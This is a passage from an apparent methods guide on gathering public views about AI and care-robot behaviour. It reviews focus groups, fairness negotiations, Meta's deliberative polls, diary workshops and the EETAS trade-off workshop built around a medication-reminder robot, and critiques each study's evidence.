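Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with three sets that AI developers had published for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into categories, sometimes putting one rule in several. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the entries from the community rules, 4% from Sparrow's and none from the other two sets. Harmlessness accounted for 11% of the community entries, compared with 30% to 73% of the developers'. Admitting uncertainty was also more prominent in the community rules.

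The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations to protect participants, so the groups had less reason to ask for protection from such content. The results therefore don't show that these communities care less about harm. The percentages are also shares of rules, not of participants. A rule entered the set even if only one of the two researchers had noted it, so the list doesn't show how many of the 44 participants would support any particular rule.

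The groups did not have to reach agreement, and Bergman and colleagues left conflicts between rules, such as harmlessness against helpfulness, for later work. Focus groups typically have this weakness, producing a rich list of rules without an order of priority. Still, several participants said that being considerate should never come at the expense of the truth. One rule was that the chatbot should give multiple perspectives on social and political issues, but also note clearly when one side has much stronger factual support. Such statements are the most useful output for a designer because they specify which principle takes priority.

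For the medication robot, an organiser could play recordings of several reminders, including one given in front of visitors and one in which the robot says it will inform the user's daughter. The moderator would then need to ask what the robot should do instead, and what the group would give up to get that.

### Negotiating until everyone agrees

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people with no background in AI to decide together how to measure whether a credit-rating program is fair. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. The researchers recruited the participants, who were 18 to 47 years old, through public and university social media.

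Fairness has many mathematical definitions, and some of them conflict in practice. The study offered eight, of which three attracted most of the support:

- **Conditional statistical parity:** among people with the same job or credit history, for example, equal shares of men and women get a good rating.
- **Counterfactual fairness:** a person's rating stays the same if nothing changes except their age, sex or status as a foreign worker.
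- **Consistency:** similar applicants get similar ratings. The software compared each applicant with the five most similar ones.

Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher and an interactive tool that explained the measures using a real set of credit records. They ranked their three favourite measures, gave reasons and set thresholds for how much unfairness they would tolerate. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally. Nobody put demographic parity first, although researchers use it most. It requires equal shares of good ratings in each group, regardless of jobs or credit history.

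Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six with mixed preferences. Each team had an hour to reach a decision that every member approved, and the researchers did not intervene.

Team 1 narrowed the options by majority vote until it was split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It settled on using conditional statistical parity as the general test, applied to subgroups such as young women, and counterfactual fairness to reconsider people who complain. One member argued against consistency because the team would have to explain to people what a "neighbour" is. That member had not fully appreciated this problem when working alone.

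In Team 2, everyone presented their three choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. The members then agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency, because one member wanted both.

Team 3 had five members because one person did not attend. The team held a debate, which two people dominated. It ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

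The teams mostly reached agreement by combining measures rather than giving any up. Luo and colleagues also scored the 18 individual rankings, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity got 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Two of the three teams nevertheless dropped consistency and kept counterfactual fairness.

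The same count for the five people in Team 3 gives conditional statistical parity 10 points and counterfactual fairness 6, yet the team put counterfactual fairness first. One of the two dominant speakers had argued for it. The result alone doesn't show whether the argument was good or the others gave in, so an organiser should ask members again in private after the discussion.

When such a negotiation only appears to succeed, it is typically because the team has added everyone's favourite measure to the list. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that measures of group and individual fairness may conflict once developers optimise for particular ones. A developer told to "use both" may therefore have to settle the conflict that the team avoided. The teams also didn't have to agree on thresholds, although participants working alone had accepted differences between groups ranging from 0 to 30 percentage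 points.

One remedy is to give the group, after any agreement, a case in which its chosen principles require different actions. The medication robot suits this because members have to choose whether it should give a reminder or stay silent, or state when it should do each. The material is also easier, since most people can understand a reminder without a tutorial, whereas eight of the 18 participants in the credit study found the tool mentally demanding.

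### Surveying people before and after a discussion

Deliberative polling combines a survey with small-group discussion. Organisers survey a large sample, let the participants discuss the issues and question experts, and then survey them again. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll about chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran with Stanford University in October 2023. It involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and went as follows:

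1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people and asked who would like to take part. It invited 3,974 of those who were interested.
2. Participants received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each.
3. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members and stepped in if someone was rude.
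4. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in larger sessions.
5. Participants completed the survey again.

Another 1,108 people, the control group, answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions. They help to separate the effect of the weekend from whatever else changed people's minds in that period:

*Effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)*

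For example, participants rated a proposal that chatbots should use past conversations even if the user doesn't know. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support among US participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15. Support in the control group also fell, by nearly 0.4, so the forum accounts for only about 0.6 of the drop. By the same calculation, the forum lowered support in Brazil by 1.15.

By this stricter test, few opinions changed. The effect was statistically significant for 11 proposals in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. With about 36 comparisons in each country, chance would produce around two significant results. Spain had one of the largest simple shifts, with support for human-like chatbots rising from 38% to 54%. Chang and colleagues rightly add that finding an opinion unchanged after a weekend of counterarguments is also a result.

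The conditions written into the proposals affected support more than the discussion did. After the forum, 34% of US participants supported letting chatbots use past conversations without the user's knowledge. Support was 75% if the user knew, and 78% if the user could also see and delete the history. The forum had lowered support for the first version by 10 percentage points, while informing the user raised it by about 40. The pattern was similar in the other three countries and for human-like chatbots. An organiser who had tested only the first version would have reported that people didn't want chatbots to remember their conversations.

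The main weakness, as with importance ratings, is that people could support two conflicting proposals. In Brazil, 64% wanted users to be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way, whether or not anyone had told them they were talking to a machine. But 78% wanted developers to train chatbots to refuse romantic relationships, so at least 42% must have supported both. The background material presented trade-offs, but the survey mostly did not make people choose.

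Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and apply their findings to whole populations. That seems too strong. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov first surveyed took part, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which seems high for the general public in 2023. Weighting by age, gender and education cannot fully correct for differences in people's interest in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. In Germany, participants and controls already disagreed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the forum, which makes the German comparison less reliable.

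Participants learned less than one might hope. The share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to produce false or nonsensical answers) rose from 40% to 60% in Germany and from 34% to 50% in the United States, so half of the US participants gave their considered judgement without knowing about this well-known fault.

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from Stanford's democracy research centre CDDRL, reports that about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals, with about 1,000 others as a control group. Participants preferred to choose what an agent remembers about them rather than have this set by default. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering and to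 be open about the tasks they complete.

After the 2023 forum, more people in all four countries agreed that chatbots would make people feel less lonely, but after the 2024 forum, agreement with a similar statement about AI fell. The countries, the technology and the background material all differed, so the comparison doesn't show why. Still, the reversal suggests that a shift after one forum is weak evidence of what well-informed people would think elsewhere.

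The sponsor's role also matters. Meta chose the countries for the first forum, and its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the results as a complement to advice from experts and other stakeholders, which leaves Meta free to decide how much weight to give them. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the later results as showing broad support for personalised AI within limits. The Stanford summary puts more emphasis on consent and on people's discomfort with agents that act without telling them. Both readings may be fair, but an organiser should publish the full tables so that others can check them. Citizens' juries are a smaller alternative to these forums and have been used to weigh accuracy against explainability in AI.

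### Starting from people's own experience

In all these methods, the organiser prepares the examples. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, had participants collect their own. Twelve researchers who used chatbots in their work kept a diary for two weeks before a workshop. Whenever a response didn't fit the situation, they noted what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. They then met in four groups of three for about three hours, online or in person, and worked through seven steps:

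1. Each person describes two diary entries.
2. They work from what happened, to why it mattered, to which value was at stake. The facilitators provide no list of values.
3. The group sorts the incidents and picks one kind of problem.
4. It writes down a goal by completing a sentence about what the chatbot should let its users do.
5. Each person picks images that represent how working with such a chatbot would feel.
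6. The group turns the images into action words, such as "guiding" or "questioning".
7. Each person sketches controls or displays that would support those actions.

One participant had asked ChatGPT about protecting distressed people in a study and got a response suggesting that leaving out those in the middle of a mental health crisis would make the research less true to lived experience. That participant's group later set the goal of working "carefully and responsibly" with vulnerable people. A researcher writing a questionnaire would be unlikely to invent this incident.

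Participants named values such as research integrity, accuracy and sustainability. Their designs ranged from a map of where a chatbot's information comes from to a daily limit on use. Some wanted to be able to stop using the chatbot, which a survey about how it should behave could easily miss. Only one group explicitly identified a trade-off, between reliability and sustainability. A diary mostly records things that went wrong, and no competing principle justifies a fault such as an invented quotation.

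Arzberger and colleagues report that participants often struggled to connect incidents to values, and values to designs. The participants were academics recruited through personal networks, and one group worked in AI, so they weren't all lay stakeholders. People with less practice in abstract discussion might need more help with the second step. A diary also requires a system that people already use, and it misses any harm they don't notice. For the medication robot, people could keep a diary about an ordinary reminder app, recording, for example, an alarm during a funeral or a dose they took only because the app kept ringing.

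### Comparing the methods

The table covers both group methods and those in which people answer alone. Sample sizes come from the studies described above. Times for the surveys, interviews and matrix are rough estimates.

| Method | Scale | Time per person | Depth of reasons | Forces a trade-off? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | Hundreds or more | Minutes | None | No | Average scores |
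| Ranking, or best and worst | Hundreds | Minutes | None | Only between abstract words | Order of priority |
| Paired choice | Hundreds or more | Minutes | Low, unless people explain each choice | Yes | A rule or a model of choices |
| Participatory value evaluation | About 2,000 | Under an hour | Moderate | Yes, through the budget | Preferred designs |
| Voting on statements | About 1,000 | Minutes | Low | No | Widely accepted statements |
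| Interview or written reasons | Dozens to thousands | Minutes to an hour | High in a good interview | Only if the question does | Draft principles |
| Ethical matrix | One or more workshops | A few hours | Moderate | No, but it reveals conflicts | Table of needs |
| Focus group on examples | 44 | About 2 hours | High | No | List of rules |
| Negotiation | 18 | 2 hours | High | Yes, unless the team can combine options | Joint decision |
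| Deliberative poll | About 900 to 1,500 | A weekend | High in discussion, low in the survey | Only if the proposals do | Percentages before and after |
| Diary and workshop | 12 | Two weeks of notes, then 3 hours | High | Only if an incident does | Values, goals and design ideas |

A simple rule is to use groups to find out which views and conditions exist, and a survey to find out how many people hold each view. It's too early for the survey if the organiser can't yet write realistic answer options.

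Many projects need both, and a few workshops should usually come first. For the medication robot, the organiser could use three or four workshops to find conditions such as "it may tell my daughter, but only about the heart tablets". A procedure built around conflicts between principles, such as EETAS, suits this stage better than a general focus group. The organiser can then write the conditions into paired choices for a thousand or more people. The order matters because a condition can change people's answers. In Meta's first forum, support for remembering conversations more than doubled once the proposal included the condition that the user would know.

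The reverse order makes sense when a large survey already exists and shows an even split, like the one Jakesch and colleagues found between fairness and performance. The organiser can then invite people from both sides to a workshop and ask what would change their minds. If the budget allows only one method, workshops are the better choice for a system that is unfamiliar or could seriously hurt someone. A survey is better for a familiar system with many users and settings that are easy to change later. The organiser shouldn't report a workshop vote of 12 to 6 across three tables as "67% of the public".

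## Running a workshop on ethical trade-offs: the EETAS procedure

EETAS, short for Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems, suits the first workshops of a project because the teams write the conflicts themselves. Menon and colleagues published it in 2022 as a four-step procedure. A year later, Menon and colleagues rearranged it into two preparatory steps and a two-phase workshop, and changed the scoring.

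Each team of 4 to 10 people gets a description of the system and a set of cards with one ethical principle on each. In phase 1, each team writes scenarios in which two of the principles conflict. In phase 2, teams swap scenarios, decide what the system should do in each, and name constraints under which they would accept a different action. The sample answers about the medication robot are illustrations, not results from real teams.

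### Describing the system

Before the workshop, the developers write a description that people can follow without technical knowledge. For the medication robot it might read:

> The robot moves around your home and talks with you. It reminds you when to take your medicine and detects whether you have opened the pill box. It keeps a record of its reminders. It can warn your doctor if your health seems to be at risk.

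The record and the warnings create the conflicts with privacy, though developers may think of them as background detail. A talking alarm clock can annoy its owner, but it doesn't raise the same privacy problem because it can't report a missed dose to anyone. The facilitator should therefore ask what the system senses and stores, and who receives the information. The robot in the EETAS pilot could exchange data with cameras and computers in the house and send health warnings to outside monitoring systems.

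The workshop should take place early, while developers can still change the design, so the description will leave some questions open, such as whether the robot repeats a reminder or can tell insulin from vitamins. The developers should answer what they can. Menon and colleagues use the remaining questions as starting points for scenarios, which is sensible because an unanswered question is often about a decision the developers haven't made.

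It helps to have an outsider check the text. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which readers look for information that a text gives too late, overemphasises or never makes clear. Writers in two workshops of five found it helpful, but all the texts were fiction, so nobody has shown that it improves the description of a robot. An organiser could simply ask someone who has never heard of the project to read the description and explain what the robot does after a refusal.

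### Preparing the cards

Menon and colleagues drew the original eight principles from published standards and guidance. The principles cover physical safety, obedience to commands, affinity with the user, data privacy, accuracy, fairness, autonomy and long-term health. The 2023 version adds a ninth, "system does not attempt to deceive". The developers and the facilitator choose the cards relevant to the system, and teams may add their own. Menon and colleagues recommend, but don't require, giving every team the same set. Sharing a set makes the later swap easier, because a team can't easily judge a conflict involving a principle it has never discussed.

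Some of the cards need an explanation. "Affinity" here means something like a friendly bond, and "accurate" could refer to the time of the reminder, the dose or the robot's guess about why the user refused. One sentence on the back of each card would keep a team from spending ten minutes on the wording.

### Phase 1: writing the scenarios

Teams can start from three questions about each function of the robot. For medication reminders, the answers might be:

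- **Who might use it?** Someone who forgets doses, but also someone who remembers perfectly well and sometimes decides to skip one.
- **Who might it affect negatively?** A partner whom the reminder wakes at six in the morning, or a user whose visitors learn what the tablets are for.
- **When might the user prefer not to have it?** At a dinner with friends, or on a day when the tablets are making them feel sick.

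The team then turns an answer into a scenario. A usable one says who is present, what the robot knows and which actions are open to it:

*A woman who lives alone takes a heart tablet every morning. Today she tells the robot not to remind her because she doesn't want to take it. At nine o'clock the pill box is still closed. The robot can stay silent or remind her anyway.*

The team should write the principle each action serves next to that action. In this example, silence serves obedience and the reminder serves long-term health. This step exposes the most common mistake, which is a scenario that describes something bad but contains no conflict. For example, if the robot announces the wrong dose, no principle on the cards supports that action, so the team has found a fault rather than a conflict. Menon and colleagues recommend that the facilitator check for this mistake when teams use guidewords,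 and the check seems just as useful when they don't.

### The five guidewords

Guidewords are a more systematic way to find scenarios. They come from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers use to find dangers in chemical plants and similar facilities. According to the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), a team goes through the plant one pipe or piece of equipment at a time and applies a list of guidewords to each. For "HIGH FLOW", for example, the team asks what could push too much liquid through the pipe, what would happen and whether existing safeguards are sufficient. The team records the problems and leaves difficult solutions for later. EETAS is divided similarly, with teams looking for conflicts in phase 1 and constraints in phase 2.

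In EETAS, the team applies each of five guidewords to each principle. Applied to "system promotes human long-term health", they might produce these scenarios:

| Guideword | What it asks the team to imagine | Possible scenario | Principle that pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOO MUCH | The robot applies the principle to too many people, too often or too strongly | It repeats the reminder every ten minutes after a refusal | Obeys human commands |
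| NOT ENOUGH | It applies the principle to too few people, too rarely or too weakly | It mentions the tablet once, quietly, because the user dislikes nagging | Promotes affinity |
| UNIFORMLY | It treats everyone the same when they need different treatment | It reminds both partners aloud at eight, although one has always managed her own tablets | Maintains human autonomy |
| INCONSISTENTLY | It behaves differently each time when people need consistency | It skips the reminder on days when the user sounds upset | Promotes affinity |
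| UNEQUALLY | It works only for some people or in some circumstances | It adapts reminders to the prescription only for users who share their medical records | Maintains data privacy |

The guidewords can help a team find a conflict, but not decide what counts as "too much". Engineers can say when the flow in a pipe is too high because the pipe has an intended rate, but nobody has specified the right amount of obedience. People who disagree about the medication case disagree about what that amount should be.

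The New South Wales Department of Planning also wants an experienced chair and a team that knows the plant's design thoroughly, and it warns that its guide alone isn't enough for a group new to HAZOP to run a study. An EETAS team is usually trying the technique for the first time and working from a short description instead of engineering drawings. The facilitator should therefore work through one guideword aloud before the teams start.

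### Why the organiser has to select

Eight principles make 28 pairs:

*8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28*

Five guidewords applied to eight principles make 40 prompts. Each phase of the pilot lasted 20 to 35 minutes, so a team that went through all 40 prompts in one phase would have 30 to 53 seconds for each, which isn't enough to write anything worth swapping. The ninth principle would bring the totals to 36 pairs and 45 prompts.

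Writing a scenario probably takes about five minutes, so a team can produce four to seven. One way to select prompts is to keep only the principles that the function most obviously affects. For medication reminders, these might be obedience, long-term health, autonomy and privacy, which give six pairs and 20 prompts. Three teams could split these, with none taking more than seven.

This selection gives the organiser much influence over the result. If the organiser drops fairness, for example, probably nobody will ask whether the robot understands a user with a strong accent. The organiser should record which cards and prompts they left out and why, and let each team use one slot for any conflict it likes.

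Even half a day can be too short to cover every prompt. In their two 2025 workshops, Menon and colleagues gave participants three robot functions and eight guidewords, which make 24 prompts. One workshop lasted half a day, but participants in both covered only some of the functions and guidewords.

### Phase 2: swapping scenarios and naming constraints

Teams now exchange their scenarios in pairs. If the number of teams is odd, they can pass the scenarios round in a circle. Each team answers three questions about every scenario it receives.

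**Is the scenario valid, given what the robot can do?** The heart-tablet scenario is valid because the robot's description includes reminders and spoken commands. A scenario in which the robot hides the tablet in the user's food is not valid unless the developers plan a robot that cooks. If the two teams can't agree that a scenario is valid, they can drop it.

**What should the robot do?** If the team prefers silence because the user has refused clearly and is an adult living in her own home, the team should write down that reason along with its choice.

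**Is there any constraint under which the team would accept the other behaviour?** Menon and colleagues suggest discussing whether it would help to tell users in advance how the robot behaves. The team might accept one further reminder if the user had agreed to this at the start, while she was well. They also suggest discussing whether a different setting or user would change the answer. The team might accept the reminder only when nobody else is in the room, or only for someone whose memory is failing.

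Teams also discuss whether the person who benefits from a behaviour has a moral right to that benefit. A reminder may benefit the user's health, but it may also benefit a son who would rather not phone every morning. A team that accepts the reminder for the user's sake may refuse it for the son's. The 2022 list also includes the useful question of what more the team would need to know. For the heart tablet, they would surely need to know how dangerous it is to miss one dose.

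A facilitator should push for constraints that someone could check. "As long as she's comfortable with it" merely repeats that the user should be happy. "If her doctor has marked this tablet as unsafe to miss" gives developers something to work with. "Never, whatever the tablet" is also a proper answer, and the record sheet needs room for it:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | User refuses today's reminder for a heart tablet |
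| Principles | Obeys human commands; promotes human long-term health |
| Preferred behaviour | Stay silent |
| Reason | She lives alone, understands the tablet and has said no |
| Constraint for accepting a reminder | The doctor has marked the tablet as unsafe to miss, and nobody else is in the room |
| Who disagrees | Two of six would accept no reminder at all |
| Still unknown | Whether the robot can tell when a visitor is present |

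In the published procedure, team members say what they "collectively" think but aren't asked to note disagreement, so a record of their answer may not show that some members disagreed.

The swap brings in people who weren't part of the original discussion, and it quickly shows whether they can understand a scenario without help from the team that wrote it. But the team that wrote the scenario never formally says what the robot should do in it. If time allows, both teams should answer, because a difference between their answers would be informative.

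A two-hour session could run as follows. Only the lengths of the two phases come from the pilot, and the other times are estimates.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10 | Welcome, consent and a private first answer to one scenario |
| 10 | Description of the robot, with questions |
| 10 | Cards, and one worked example |
| 35 | Phase 1: each team writes four to seven scenarios |
| 10 | Break, during which the facilitator checks the scenarios |
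| 35 | Phase 2: teams swap, choose behaviours and name constraints |
| 10 | Private second answer to the same scenario, and close |

### The sliding-bar tool

Teams can use a physical model called EETAS-TOY, which looks a little like the block-stacking game Jenga. A solid block stands for the robot, and bars slide through it. Each bar represents two competing principles, which the team writes on removable labels. For the heart tablet, one end would read "obeys human commands" and the other "promotes human long-term health". Moving the bar towards one end gives that principle more weight and the other less.

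In the 2022 description, teams can also join bars to show that one principle is involved in several trade-offs. Privacy might compete with health, because the robot could warn the doctor, and also with accuracy, because the robot needs data to recognise a real emergency. To separate the two, the team has to propose a design requirement, such as having the robot analyse the data at home and send only the warning.

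The pilot teams used the tool for 45% of the time they spent writing scenarios, not counting time spent fidgeting with it or learning how it worked. They hardly used it when they discussed constraints. This makes sense, since a bar can show how much health a team would give up for obedience, but it can't express a condition such as "only for tablets on the doctor's list". A good constraint also often removes part of the conflict, so the bar doesn't need to move.

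Participants rated the tool from 0 to 5, with averages of 3.3 for helping them understand trade-offs and 3.7 for helping them communicate about them. The published 3.7 can't be right, because the paper also reports averages of 3.8 for people with a robotics background and 4.1 for the others, and the average for everyone can't be lower than both. The pilot also had no team working without the tool for comparison. An organiser on a small budget could draw a line on paper and use a coin as the slider.

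### How the points reward compromise

Teams can also play phase 2 as a game. In the 2022 version, a team earned points for each scenario in which it found constraints that made at least two balances of principles acceptable, and more if the teams voted that the constraints were feasible. The 2023 version has three kinds of award, which the partner team hands out:

- 1 point to a team for each of its scenarios that the partner team considers valid
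- 2 points for agreeing within the team on a preferred behaviour for a valid scenario
- 3 further points for constraints under which the team would accept a different behaviour, provided that the partner team thinks them feasible

Suppose two teams each receive five valid scenarios and reach agreement on all of them. One team finds an acceptable constraint every time and earns 25 points. The other believes the robot should never override a refusal, gives that answer each time and earns 10. The second team may have understood the scenarios well, but it earns 15 fewer points because it holds a firm view.

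The 2 points for agreement create a similar pressure inside the team, because a member who still disagrees after a few minutes is keeping everybody from earning them. An organiser who reads that the team agreed on all five scenarios can't tell whether the members were convinced or wanted to win.

People often stop at their first preference. Points may encourage them to look for a condition they would accept but wouldn't otherwise have thought of, and such constraints are probably the most useful thing a team can give a designer. The game seems a reasonable way to produce ideas, but it has a built-in bias towards compromise when used to measure what people want.

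Organisers can leave out the scoring, which is optional, or give 3 points for either a constraint or a clear reason why no constraint would work, and none for agreement. In either case, each member should afterwards say in private whether they would accept the constraint their team named. Developers should also judge whether the constraint is feasible, because a partner team may not know whether a robot can recognise a visitor.

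### What the pilot found

Menon and colleagues tested EETAS in one workshop at the University of Hertfordshire with fewer than 20 volunteers. Researchers observed three teams of four or five. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 14, six with a background in robotics and eight without. Because 93% of participants had a background in design, the pilot provides little evidence of how the procedure works with lay stakeholders.

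The participants worked only with the original eight principles and couldn't add others. There wasn't time to use the guidewords, the most distinctive tool for writing scenarios, so the pilot provides no evidence about them.

Participants rated their own understanding of ethical trade-offs on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("very well"):

| Background | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
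| No robotics background | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Robotics background | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Both papers report a "58% greater improvement" among people without a robotics background. That doesn't follow from the published averages:

*(1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.8 = 50%*

The researchers may have calculated the figure from unrounded averages. But averages that round to these numbers could produce anything from about 22% to 86%. A chart in the 2022 paper also shows 2.5 instead of 2.6, which would make the figure about 63%. With only eight people in one group and six in the other, none of these percentages is worth much attention.

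The comparison also favours people who started lower, because they had more room to improve. Participants without a robotics background gained 1.2 of a possible 2.4 points, and those with one gained 0.8 of a possible 1.6. Both groups made half the improvement the scale allowed, so by this measure the workshop helped them equally.

It isn't quite clear when participants gave the "before" score. According to the 2022 paper, they gave both scores after the workshop. The 2023 paper adds that they also rated their understanding at the start, but doesn't say which "before" rating it reports. In hindsight, people tend to rate their earlier selves lower than they did at the time, which makes any gain look larger. *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results of outcome-based evaluation in undergraduate medical education* found that this effect was small among medical students,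 adding about 3% to the measured gain, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the pilot.

The lack of a control group is a much bigger problem. After an hour or so of talking about robots, most people would probably say that they understood the subject better, whatever procedure they had followed. Most participants also had existing connections to the university, and some may have wanted to be kind to their hosts. The same doubt applies to the finding that 94% rated the process at 3 or above for helpfulness. (No whole number of people out of 14 gives 94%, so this figure may contain a small error or come from a different count.)

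Menon and colleagues describe their results as indicative trends and don't claim statistical significance. But their 2023 conclusion that the workshop succeeds in including people unfamiliar with technology is too strong. People without a robotics background may still be familiar with technology, and nearly everyone in the room had a background in design.

The two papers leave out the most useful data. According to the 2022 paper, participants ranked the eight principles before and after the workshop, but neither paper reports whether the rankings changed, which behaviours the teams preferred, or which constraints they named. The pilot shows that a group of mostly design-trained volunteers could get through a shortened version of the procedure and liked it, but not whether another group would have wanted the same behaviours from the robot.

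### What a better test would measure

A better test would randomly assign lay participants to EETAS teams or to teams that only discuss the same robot, with the same cards and for the same time. Any difference would then come from the procedure. Some EETAS teams could work without points, to test whether scoring produces more constraints and whether people still accept them when there is nothing to win.

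Self-rated understanding should give way to a task. Each participant could read a new scenario alone and name the competing principles, what each action would sacrifice and a constraint that would change their mind. People who don't know which kind of team the participant was in would mark the answers. The study should also record:

- how many scenarios contain a real conflict, and how many different pairs of principles they cover
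- each person's private choice before the session, straight after it and a few weeks later
- whether separate teams name similar constraints for the same scenario
- whether participants recognise their own views in the team's record
- whether developers change anything after reading it

Analysts should treat the team as the unit of analysis, because members influence one another. The pilot therefore had three cases, not 14, and a serious comparison would need many more. Developers' decisions would be the hardest outcome to measure, but they matter most, because a workshop achieves little if designers don't use its results, even if everyone enjoys it.

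### DEETAS, the version for one person

Menon and colleagues developed Digital EETAS (DEETAS) for people who can't travel to a workshop or don't want to argue with strangers. These may include many of the older and frailer people for whom companies design assistive robots. A facilitator and the developers film a robot in several scenarios, preferably ones that workshop teams have written. If the planned robot doesn't exist yet, they can film another one. Each participant watches the videos online and moves digital versions of the sliding bars to show how the robot should balance the principles. There are no points, and participants don't write scenarios or choose the principles.

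The researchers filmed five scenarios in the university's Robot House, with members of their team acting beside a robot called Care-O-bot:

| What the robot does | Principles listed |
|---|---|
| Starts a chat about a television programme that the user has just watched | Affinity, privacy |
| Says in front of others that a medicine is making a health problem worse and suggests stopping it; the user refuses and asks the robot to go on managing her health | Privacy, health, obedience, autonomy |
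| Urges a user to have a medical examination by falsely saying that others present have had one | Privacy, health, accuracy |
| Does a whole task for someone who finds it difficult, but gives little help to someone who can manage with effort | Fairness, obedience, autonomy |
| Gives two people drinks of different sizes and explains aloud that their bodies need different amounts of calories | Fairness, accuracy, health, autonomy, privacy |

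Fewer than 20 people tried the tool, and the percentages are consistent with a group of ten. They were contacts of the researchers, but none had a background in robotics or design or had attended the workshop. Eighty percent found the tool very or somewhat easy to use, and 90% usually or always felt in control. Half had to guess how it worked the first time, but by the later scenarios 80% rarely had to. The study took 22 minutes on average, including 4 minutes watching the videos.

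These results show that the tool is usable, at least for people who are comfortable completing a study online. The researchers collected no personal information, so nobody can tell whether any participants were old or frail. They also don't report how participants set the bars, so there are no findings about their preferences.

The videos need more work. The last one lists five principles, which make ten pairs, and participants spent an average of 2.5 minutes per scenario moving the bars. Someone who objects to the robot's remark about body size may have trouble expressing that by balancing five principles. In the third video, the robot lies, but the researchers had left out the deception card because they considered it too complex, so a participant who objected to the lie could only record this as a concern about accuracy.

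For the medication robot, two principles per video would be enough. One video could show the user refusing the reminder and end before the robot reacts, so that the robot's behaviour doesn't suggest an answer. The organiser should add the phase 2 question below the bar, asking which constraint would make the other behaviour acceptable. Without this question, DEETAS produces a position on a scale but loses the conditions and reasons that make the team version worth running.

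### Later workshops

In 2023, Menon and colleagues planned two more EETAS workshops, a large one with developers, users and regulators, and a smaller one with schoolchildren. No report of either seems to have been published. The biggest gap in the evidence is still whether EETAS results can influence a design, which the large workshop would have tested with a prototype robot.

The closest later work is the 2025 study by Menon and colleagues, which used guidewords with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school and with five university researchers. One of the three functions they examined was a medication reminder. Participants noticed, for example, that a user might come to trust the robot with wider medical matters, or might forget having agreed to its monitoring. Of the school participants who answered the question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method.

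Participants in these workshops looked for ethical hazards and weren't asked to choose between principles, so the workshops don't test EETAS. They do suggest that teenagers with no technical training can work with guidewords, which the EETAS pilot never tried. Participants found the discussion the guidewords prompted most helpful, so the researchers suggest that the facilitator gradually stop leading and start taking notes. In an EETAS workshop, phase 2 would be a natural time to do this, because by then the teams know the robot and the cards, and the facilitator can concentrate on recording their reasons accurately.

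## Recruiting participants and composing teams

An organiser has to decide whom to recruit and then how to divide them into teams. If no participant needs help with medication, the teams will lack that view however they are composed. If the organiser recruits people who need this help but places each of them alone among more confident talkers, they may never mention what only they know.

The evidence about recruitment comes from AI projects that reported whom they recruited but didn't compare recruitment methods. Most of the evidence about whom to seat together comes from experiments in which people discussed politics or money, not AI.

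### Who is in the room

The cheapest method is self-selection, in which the organiser advertises and takes whoever replies. Menon and colleagues (2023) explain that this works badly for care robots because people who volunteer for technology trials and surveys resemble early adopters, the roughly 11% of UK consumers who buy new technology first. Early adopters tend to be young, male, highly educated and wealthy, whereas users of assistive robots are often old or frail. In one survey on social robots that they cite, only 5% of respondents were over 55.

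The paper also cites a UK government survey in which older people were notably more concerned about data privacy. A workshop full of early adopters could therefore underestimate how much users mind a robot telling the doctor about a missed dose.

The EETAS pilot, which recruited mainly through university contacts, had this problem too. Its participants were aged 19 to 61, with an average age of 37, so probably few of them were typical users of a care robot.

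Choosing among volunteers helps only partly, because balancing job titles can't correct for any interest in AI that volunteers share. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel on transparency in medical AI at Geneva University Hospitals. The researchers chose 31 of 44 applicants, including clinicians, administrators, software developers, medical students, and six patients, caregivers or parents. The mix of roles was good, but all 29 people who answered the first questionnaire had already used AI, and the researchers acknowledge that volunteers are probably curious about it.

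In purposive sampling, the organiser lists the kinds of people whose views are needed and then recruits each kind. Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, did this for a program that examines cell samples for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. They chose 31 people for their expertise, their knowledge of a related research project, or their role in a group such as a patient charity. This method can guarantee that every role is present, but organisers mostly invite people they already know. A charity's representative may also be a practised speaker with an official position to defend, and may want something different from a person who recently had the test.

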